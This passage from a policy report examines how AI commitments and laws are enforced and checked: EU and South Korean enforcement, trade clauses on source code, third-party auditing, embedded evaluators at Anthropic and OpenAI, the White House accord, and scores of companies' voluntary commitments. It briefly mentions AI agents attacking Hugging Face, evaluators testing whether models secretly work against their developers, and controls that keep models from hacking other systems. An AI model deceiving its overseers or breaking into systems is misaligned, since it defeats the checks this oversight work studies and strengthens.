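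| December 2025 | Fined X €120 million after almost two years | Inference only, from the length of the case |
| 23 July 2026 | Fined Google €890 million in the middle of a tariff dispute | Evidence against a halt; the modest size may have other causes |

On 22 October 2026, Penfrat (2026) quoted a POLITICO report that Washington had again refused to lower tariffs on steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. According to the report, which cited two unnamed people, the Commission passed this message on to national governments. The Commission declined to comment. Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier hinted that cuts to the 50% steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on looser digital rules.

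Where the Commission did hold back, security may have concerned it more than trade. Šefčovič said of the 2025 trade deal, "it's about security, it's about Ukraine", according to The Parliament Magazine's *Blackmail or realpolitik*. Europe relies on American military help, which may make it more reluctant to upset Washington than its steel exports alone would.

This record gives more reason to expect slow cases under the AI Act than no cases. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and most developers of the most powerful models are American. The office is also short of staff, so it would be especially hard to tell whether American pressure had caused a delay. The EU's postponement of the duties for high-risk systems is weak evidence of American influence, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. Stronger evidence would be the office shelving a case it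 had finished preparing against an American developer while continuing similar cases against European or Chinese developers.

### South Korea's grace period

South Korea has a broad AI law in force but has openly postponed most of its enforcement. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, says the act took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry is running a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally postpone both fines and the investigations that could lead to them, except in cases of serious harm to society, such as deaths or human rights violations.

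The grace period fits Holland's definition of forbearance more closely than the EU's postponement does. The duties already apply to companies, the government could punish breaches, and it can end the grace period whenever it likes. But unlike the forbearance she studied in Latin America, the grace period is a published policy with an official explanation. The ministry says it wants to ease the early stages of the law and keep regulation to a minimum, and it runs a help desk to tell companies what the law requires.

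The ministry has not mentioned trade as a reason for the grace period. South Korea did face some American pressure, since it promised in a joint statement in November 2025 not to discriminate against American companies in its rules on digital services. But that statement concerned matters such as online platforms and fees for using telecoms networks. The grace period also benefits Korean companies, which would otherwise have had to comply at short notice, so attributing it to American pressure would be guesswork.

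For large AI developers, the investigations matter more than the fines. The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is negligible for a major company. But the act also requires developers to identify, assess and reduce the risks of systems that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect people's fundamental rights. During the grace period, the ministry will generally not check whether developers have done this, so a developer's statement that it has complied gives about as much assurance as a voluntary promise, even though compliance is a legal duty.

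### Adopting a standard to satisfy outsiders

Governments sometimes adopt stricter rules because foreign lenders, investors or customers may refuse to do business with a country that doesn't meet an international standard. If passing the law is enough to satisfy them, the government has little reason to pay for enforcing it.

After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the rich countries behind them blamed poor regulation in the region and pressed governments to adopt international standards on bank supervision, company management and accounting. In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political economist Andrew Walter followed what happened in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand. He found that compliance was often superficial, which he called "mock compliance".

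Capital rules, for example, require banks to hold enough capital to survive losses. A government can copy the international minimum into law and require every bank to report its capital. If the supervisor then lets banks count doubtful loans as sound, the reported figures will meet the standard while the banks remain weak. An outside official who reads the law and the reports will conclude that the country complies.

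Walter argues that governments choose mock compliance when openly refusing the standard would be damaging, for example because investors would leave, and when real compliance would be expensive for powerful local firms. It also has to be hard for outsiders to tell mock compliance from real compliance. He found more genuine compliance where outsiders can check easily, as with an IMF standard on publishing economic data. Anyone can see that a statistic is missing, but judging whether a bank's loans are sound requires access to the bank.

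A similar pattern appears in labour law. In Davies and Vadlamannati's estimates, countries that ratified the International Labour Organization's conventions on union rights had better laws afterwards but worse practice. Ratifying may have encouraged workers to report more violations, which would make practice look worse. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that signing a treaty is enough to change how employers behave.

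### When trade improves practice

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade can also spread strict standards, a pattern he called the California effect. California had tougher limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers that wanted to sell there had to build cleaner cars, which gave them less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere. German manufacturers had already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they exported to America, so they had less to fear from stricter European limits than French and Italian makers of small cars.

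The effect depends on a large market whose authorities can check imports. A regulator can test an imported car, although the diesel scandal showed that a manufacturer can cheat a predictable test. No test of a T-shirt will show whether the factory paid its workers. Vogel's argument therefore applies better to rules about products than to rules about how companies make them.

Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, looked for a California effect in labour rights across 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong legal protection for unions tended to have stronger labour laws. The effect on practice was weaker, which is consistent with mock compliance.

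Cambodia's garment industry shows how a buyer can also influence practice. In 1999, the United States limited how many garments it imported from each country, and it made an agreement offering to increase Cambodia's quota each year if factories substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and core international standards. The ILO inspected the factories, and the Cambodian government allowed only participating factories to export to the United States under the quota.

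This arrangement avoided several problems that normally weaken enforcement. The inspectors didn't work for the Cambodian ministry, whose staff were poorly paid, so where they went didn't depend on local politics or a small budget. American officials had to judge conditions in the factories before deciding on the bonus, so a good labour code wasn't enough to earn it. A larger quota benefited the whole industry, so factory owners had a reason to want their competitors to comply. Conditions improved while garment exports grew quickly.

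The worldwide quota system ended at the start of 2005, and the bonus ended with it. The inspections continued as a programme called Better Factories Cambodia, partly because foreign brands valued them. But the programme stopped publishing the names of factories that broke the rules, and did not resume until 2014. Ang, Brown and colleagues (2012) found that improvement slowed once the names were no longer public, although conditions did not return to their earlier level. The programme also covered only exporting garment factories and had limited success in protecting unions. In 2020 the EU withdrew part of Cambodia's tariff-free access to its market, citing violations that included restrictions on workers' freedom to organise.

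A trade condition can partly make up for weak enforcement if the buyer pays for evidence about conduct and is willing to withdraw the reward. Its effect also depends on the buyer's priorities, which can change for reasons unrelated to factory conditions.

### Trade clauses on source code

Trade agreements can also limit what a government may ask to see. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, restricts demands for source code, the instructions that programmers write to make software work. Under Article 19.16, no member country may require "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" owned by a person of another member country, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code". The ban applies when a government makes such a demand a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software, or products containing it, in its territory.

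Supporters of such clauses want to stop governments from making foreign companies hand over their code to enter a market, because local competitors might then get the companies' technology. American businesses had complained in particular about such demands from China.

The second paragraph makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company "to preserve and make available" its source code or algorithm "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". This is "subject to safeguards against unauthorized disclosure", and according to a footnote, handing over the code should not harm its status as a trade secret.

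Other trade agreements set different limits on when governments can demand source code. The limits in the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, apply only to mass-market software and not to software for critical infrastructure. The agreement has no express exception for regulators' investigations, but it lets a government require changes to code that breaks its laws. The trade agreement between the EU and Britain lets courts, competition authorities and regulators responsible for users' online safety demand source code.

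Critics and software industry groups disagree about whether these clauses hinder checks on AI. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argued in *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) that they could prevent governments from holding companies to account for what their software does. The American campaign group Rethink Trade has made a similar argument against the North American clause. Industry groups reply that the exception already gives regulators what they need, and that officials can usually test a system's behaviour without reading its code.

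Much of the disagreement over the North American clause is about the word "specific". If a regulator suspects that a developer skipped a safety test, it can clearly open an investigation and ask for the code. It is less clear whether a government could require every developer to submit code for approval before release, without any suspicion. Defenders can point to the words "inspection" and "examination", which often describe routine checks. Critics can answer that a standing demand on a whole industry isn't specific.

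The exception also names only regulators and courts. A law giving independent auditors or university researchers the right to read foreign companies' source code might breach the clause, unless the auditors were acting for a regulator. A government could try to defend such a law under the agreement's general exceptions, which allow some measures to protect life, health or privacy, but those defences have usually failed in trade disputes.

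It is uncertain how far the clause covers the most advanced AI models. A model's abilities depend largely on its weights, which are numbers produced by training, not code that someone writes. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", and a table of numbers doesn't easily fit that definition. The clause probably covers the programs that train a model or filter its answers. It doesn't mention test results, internal documents or supervised access to a running model, which may be more useful to an auditor than the code.

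The clause also doesn't protect companies from their own governments, because it covers only software owned by someone in another member country. The United States could demand code from OpenAI without breaching it. The EU has no such agreement with the United States, so the clause doesn't limit the AI Office's power to ask an American developer for access to a model, including its source code.

In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for source code rules in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies. The text negotiators produced in 2024 left the subject out. The North American clause on source code remained in force, and no trade panel is known to have interpreted it. Until one does, a Canadian or Mexican regulator that wants to read an American developer's code would be on safer legal ground investigating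 that company than requiring every developer to submit its code in advance.

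## What makes a promise checkable, and who checks it

A regulator can often demand documents from a company, within limits such as trade agreement clauses that protect source code. Someone checking a voluntary commitment depends instead on how the company worded the promise, what evidence its conduct leaves and whom it gives access.

### Four conditions for verification

If a restaurant promises to serve fresh fish, nobody can hold it to that, because "fresh" could mean almost anything. A promise to serve fish within two days of landing is easier to check, because the delivery notes would show a breach. Diners still can't check unless someone shows them the notes. And if the restaurant changes "two days" to "four" on its website whenever a delivery is late, it will never appear to have broken its promise.

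An outsider can verify a promise if four conditions hold:

1. The promise is specific enough for people to agree in advance on what would break it.
2. Keeping or breaking it leaves evidence.
3. An outsider can reach that evidence without relying on the company to select it.
4. The text stays fixed long enough for someone to compare it with what the company did.

These four conditions concern only whether anyone can check a promise. A promise that meets all four may still be worth little, such as a company's promise to hold a safety meeting every January.

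In AI, it is hard to make a promise both specific and lasting. A developer that names an exact test in its safety framework may find a year later that the test is useless and have good reason to change the text. Vaguer wording would last longer but give outsiders less to check. A company can ease the problem by dating each version and explaining each change, so that outsiders can judge its conduct by the version in force at the time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some commitments seemed to have weakened between versions. Without a log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had sensibly updated a commitment or backed away from it.

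### Three promises compared

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework had a deadline and called for a public document, so it is about as easy to check as a promise can be. METR could count the published frameworks without asking any company for access.

It is harder to judge whether a document deserves to be called a framework. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria are demanding, since those industries have decades of experience. They also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Still, a company can keep its promise to publish a framework by publishing a document that commits it to very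 little.

The White House promise to secure model weights is much harder to check. A careless employee, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service call for different defences, so a more specific promise would say which of these the defences should withstand. The company holds all the evidence of compliance, such as records of who opened the files and reports from specialists it paid to break in. It has good reason not to publish a description of its defences, so an outsider would have to inspect the evidence at the company and keep most of what they learned secret.

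A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence of good security, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the company itself may not notice.

The promise to halt development above a risk threshold is also hard to check, because it applies only if a model reaches the threshold. If a company never halts, outsiders can't tell whether its models never became dangerous enough, it reduced the risk in time, or it crossed the threshold and carried on. A checker would need to see the test results and learn who decided what to do next. The checker would also need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities, since a company that tests half-heartedly may never find a reason to stop.

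Vague wording makes these promises harder to check. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so their standards can loosen when a rival releases a riskier model, even if nobody edits the framework.

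A promise not to release a dangerous model is somewhat easier to check than a promise not to develop one, because customers can see what is on sale but not what a company is training or using internally.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

When the evidence has to stay confidential, the usual solution is a third-party audit, in which a body that is neither the company nor the regulator examines the evidence and tells everyone else what it shows. Outsiders then have to trust the auditor, whom the company often chooses and pays.

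The best evidence on whether it matters who does the checking comes from Gujarat. After a 1996 court order, the state required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the regulator whose extra inspections later did little to improve compliance. Each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee, which was often too low to pay for careful measurements. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

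Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
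- In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the usual system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported smoke with particulate matter (soot and dust) above the limit in only 7% of cases, while independent measurements were above it in 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit.

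In a survey after the experiment, pollution was also about 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with the new system, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction.

Some auditors worked under both systems during the experiment and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came mainly from their incentives rather than their skill or character. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because most of the changes began together.

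Two features of the Gujarat case may not carry over to AI. The reports there went to a regulator that could close a plant, so managers had reason to fear an honest reading, whereas a developer's private promise usually has no such regulator behind it. A second engineer could also fairly easily measure the smoke from the same chimney. Methods for testing whether a model might deceive its developers are less settled, and two competent teams could honestly disagree.

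### The Ali Enterprises fire

An audit can fail even when the promise is easy to check. On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard that covers child labour, hours, pay, and health and safety. An American non-profit, Social Accountability International, wrote the standard. RINA, an Italian certification company, issued the certificate based on an inspection by a local subcontractor.

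Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of the workers. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. The certificate could not have prevented arson, but usable exits would have saved many lives, and checking them was part of the inspection. RINA denied responsibility for the deaths.

All four conditions seem to have held. A rule that workers must be able to get out is specific, a locked door is physical evidence, an inspector could walk up to it, and the standard had not changed. The checking failed. Under SA8000, the factory pays the certifier, as the plants in Gujarat paid their auditors. A separate body had accredited RINA as a competent certifier. An inspection covers only the days it takes place, so a manager can unlock a door in the morning and lock it again when the inspector leaves.

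This disaster suggests that accreditation and a clear standard are not enough if nobody repeats the auditor's work. One case can't show how often certificates are wrong, though, because nobody investigates certified factories that have not had a fire.

### What an AI audit could look like

The most detailed proposal for AI is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that private auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare the companies' practices with their own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses internally but has not released.

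Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of existing practice, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Recommended as the starting point for all frontier AI |
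| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of its risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Until AAL-4 is feasible, even a good auditor can't fully check the promises that matter most, because a determined company could have hidden a result showing that a model had crossed a threshold. An audit at a lower level can still catch carelessness and exaggeration, and it makes lying riskier because more people would have to keep the secret.

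Auditors would need access to a company's staff, training records, computing budgets and minutes of decisions, and to the inner workings of its model. To protect trade secrets, the company could show its most sensitive material on its premises to a few auditors who sign strict confidentiality agreements. Auditors could also use AI to summarise documents that the company can't share directly, though they would need to trust the summary.

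Because models change so often, an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Someone would have to monitor the company continuously to know when that happens. Auditing is also hard because AI systems are developing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, as Krywko (2026) observed in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

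The proposal addresses some of the problems with auditor independence seen in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, it would help check auditors' work.

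Some of the proposal's supporters have a professional interest in more audits. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models; UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products; and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI. They know the practical problems better than most people. Co-authors do not necessarily agree with every claim.

### How far frameworks commit to outside audits

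Companies promise much less in their own safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that independent oversight was largely absent from the twelve they studied. Seven scored zero even on internal audit, in which a separate team within the company checks other teams' work. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero.

Frameworks that mention outsiders tend to let the company decide when to involve them. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised outside testing if it judged that a launch warranted it and good testers were available. An outsider could hardly prove a breach, because OpenAI makes that judgement itself. Anthropic made a more specific promise in its 2024 framework, to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its main procedures.

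A company's practice can also get ahead of its written framework. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both giving outside evaluators deeper access than these commitments had required. But a company can withdraw access it never promised without breaking a commitment.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

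Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the middle tier |

METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, was in the lowest when it reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

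Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested the arrangement. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

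METR, an outsider, therefore saw the evidence, but the public did not. Readers can't check METR's reasoning, but they know what kinds of evidence are missing, which most company safety reports don't tell them. Whether that is enough depends on how much they trust METR.

METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers, which removes the main problem in Gujarat, but it does have personal ties to them. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. Companies and safety officials say the field is small and former developers make good evaluators, as former accountants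 make good auditors. But some White House officials think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies.

An evaluator that takes no money may still depend on a company for access. If METR published a damaging report, Anthropic could decline to invite it back, and METR would lose the access its work relies on. According to CNA, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish because of concerns about trade secrets, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

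Other arrangements are closer to the old Gujarat system. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose fees it pays directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had published an open letter against embedding evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic itself wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has a business reason to preserve the relationship.

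OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four groups may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo will study whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will instead help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It will publish what it finds, but its role in developing the models leaves it poorly placed to judge them.

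Interviews are only useful if employees feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries interviews by CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that his former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Outsiders can't settle who is right about the dismissals, but such fear would reduce what evaluators learn in either case.

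Evaluators also have to deal with texts that change during a review. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report while Anthropic was preparing to change the report. METR published two versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another if changes in the final text affected its opinion. This is a good approach, but it takes time and works only if the company tells the evaluator about the changes.

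### Government evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Governments pay for them, so they don't need developers' fees, and they can use secret information about weapons that private evaluators lack. But they have no general legal right to examine a company's models before release, so they work mainly through agreements with individual companies. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes on the same day, and that the American one also made agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI.

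When access is voluntary, a company can influence how much an evaluation reveals. It can supply a model a few days before launch, when there is little time for tests and strong pressure not to delay, or supply an early version that differs from the one customers will use. It can also decide whether evaluators may test the model with its safeguards switched off, which they need to do to learn how dangerous the model would be if someone got around those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually give outside assessors access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

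A government institute has one advantage over a private evaluator in these negotiations, because legislators might respond to a refusal by making access compulsory. Access is already compulsory in the EU, where the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. The advantage is smaller in a country whose government has said it doesn't want such a law.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the US government to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Officials met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports the outcome. Outsiders can't judge whether a company has followed a text they haven't seen, even if the company and the officials know what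 it requires.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of control. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for these layers, and CNA (2026) listed the dates from a White House statement.

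| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the abilities and behaviour of its models, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
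| Board committee | Receive the reports and see that the company deals with problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates made the accord more specific. Anyone can see whether a company has announced its process, and a company with no auditor to name in January will be in an awkward position. The commitment on the board is looser, because a company whose committee fails to meet can still claim it aimed to.

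The accord is much less specific about the quality of the controls. The auditor will assess whether they are "operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Since each company designs its own controls, an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls are operating as the company intended. The accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop training or withhold a model.

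All four layers should leave evidence, such as test records, audit reports and committee minutes. But the accord does not require a company to publish any of it, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Nor does it set a penalty, name an agency to supervise the companies or say what the board must do about a serious finding. An outsider may learn only that an auditor visited. Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements with evaluators go further than this, and both companies have linked them to the accord, but the accord would allow much less.

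Each company also chooses its own auditor, and there is no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The White House statement of 3 December refers to companies that will "hire" an auditor. Read literally, this is the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The six signatories could improve on it without any new law by paying into a common fund, letting someone else assign the auditors and having a second team repeat part of each audit.

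The page that the leaders signed has not changed, but much of the accord's meaning will come from the standards and best practices that the companies agreed to develop at regular meetings. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Companies would therefore write the standards that their own auditors use to judge them. Crowell & Moring adds that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

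The order of the dates is also odd, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. This could help if auditors point out gaps in the draft standards, but it could also lead an auditor to help write standards that it later applies.

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, warned about a similar conflict of interest. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she argued that a firm's favourable report on a company's controls deserves scrutiny if the firm helped design them. She also pointed out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She recommended minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate,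 accreditation.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so such rules could bring it business and keep out competitors without accreditation. Her description of the gaps is still easy to confirm, because the accord is one page long and the Mondaq analysis lists the same omissions. Her remedies deserve more caution, since RINA was accredited when it certified Ali Enterprises.

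## Which promises are kept

Outside evaluators have only recently gained broad access to a few AI companies, so most evidence about which promises companies keep comes from documents the companies chose to publish. Those documents show much more about how companies word and revise their promises than about what their staff do.

Selective honouring means keeping the promises that cost little or are easily seen, and neglecting, narrowing or withdrawing the others. For example, a hotel might promise fresh flowers in the lobby every day, a monthly test of the fire alarms and new mattresses every five years, then change the flowers daily, skip most of the alarm tests and delete the promise about mattresses. Because selective honouring is a pattern across a set of promises, nobody can identify it from one promise alone.

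Three other situations can look similar. An open breach is a visible failure to keep a single promise, as when the hotel advertises a 24-hour reception and locks the door at midnight. Poor disclosure occurs when the hotel tests its alarms every month but never publishes the log, so guests can't tell it apart from a hotel that doesn't test them. Rewriting occurs when the hotel changes "monthly" to "regularly", so that what it does no longer breaks its promise.

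Rewriting is part of selective honouring only when companies mainly rewrite the expensive or hidden promises. A hotel that replaces monthly alarm tests with hourly sensor checks has also rewritten its promise, but its guests are safer.

### Policies for display

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them, and then keep those policies from affecting their daily work. This is called decoupling. A hotel may have a fire manual and a safety officer while the night staff switch off the alarms so that guests can sleep. The manual is still useful because it reassures insurers. Governments do something similar when they pass a banking law to satisfy foreign lenders and then do not enforce it.

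Decoupling can happen without any plan to deceive, because managers may write a policy sincerely and then give nobody the time, budget or authority to carry it out.

An AI developer would be decoupling if it published a framework that made each launch depend on test results, while its product team launched on schedule whatever the results. An outsider could prove this only with internal test records and an account of who decided what. A company can also keep only some of its promises without decoupling, by following a few fully and openly withdrawing the rest.

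### What the White House signatories could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments of 2023, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the wording of the text, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff handle its model weights. A company scored a point on an indicator only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

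OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, had the six highest scores. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

| Commitment, or part of one | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 100% |
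| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% |
| Share information with other companies | 56.3% |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34.4% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share non-public information with government | 12.5% |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% |

Some of these scores fit the idea that companies honour their commitments selectively. Every company described what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Every company had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. This was enough to score the point for joining a forum, and it is much less demanding than opening models to officials. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

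Cost and visibility don't explain some of the other scores. Helping citizens to understand AI is cheap and public, yet no company scored a point for it. Half of the 16 companies scored nothing for paying outsiders to report flaws, though a company that pays them has good reason to advertise it. Commercial value might predict the scores better, but nobody has tested this.

Protection of model weights scored worst of the eight commitments, and eleven companies got zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, and Anthropic was the only company that described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but its scores for individual companies fit only 17%.)

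A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The company may protect its weights well but say nothing because publishing details could help a thief. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never promised to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues may also have missed a document, because companies often delete them or make them hard to find. The commitment may hardly apply to some signatories, which largely don't develop models. Even so, at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weight security, so the companies that disclosed nothing could probably have disclosed something without putting their models at risk.

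A point is also weak evidence that a company keeps its promise. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling audio and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. Among the eight companies that do, the average was 83.9%. Meta scored the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

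Part of this pattern also comes from the method. Only published evidence could score, so promises that companies carry out in public were bound to score better than those they carry out in private. The scores therefore can't show that companies neglect the less visible promises. They also can't show whether signing changed what any company did, since many of these practices may have already existed or been on their way.

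A journalist's survey had similar results. A year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and labelling, but less progress on information sharing and public reporting.

### Who published a safety framework

It is clearer whether companies kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, and that number had not changed by September 2026, when Zhu (2026) finished collecting every public version of these documents for *Silent Revision*. METR's earlier list of the signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, helps identify the other eight.

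| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
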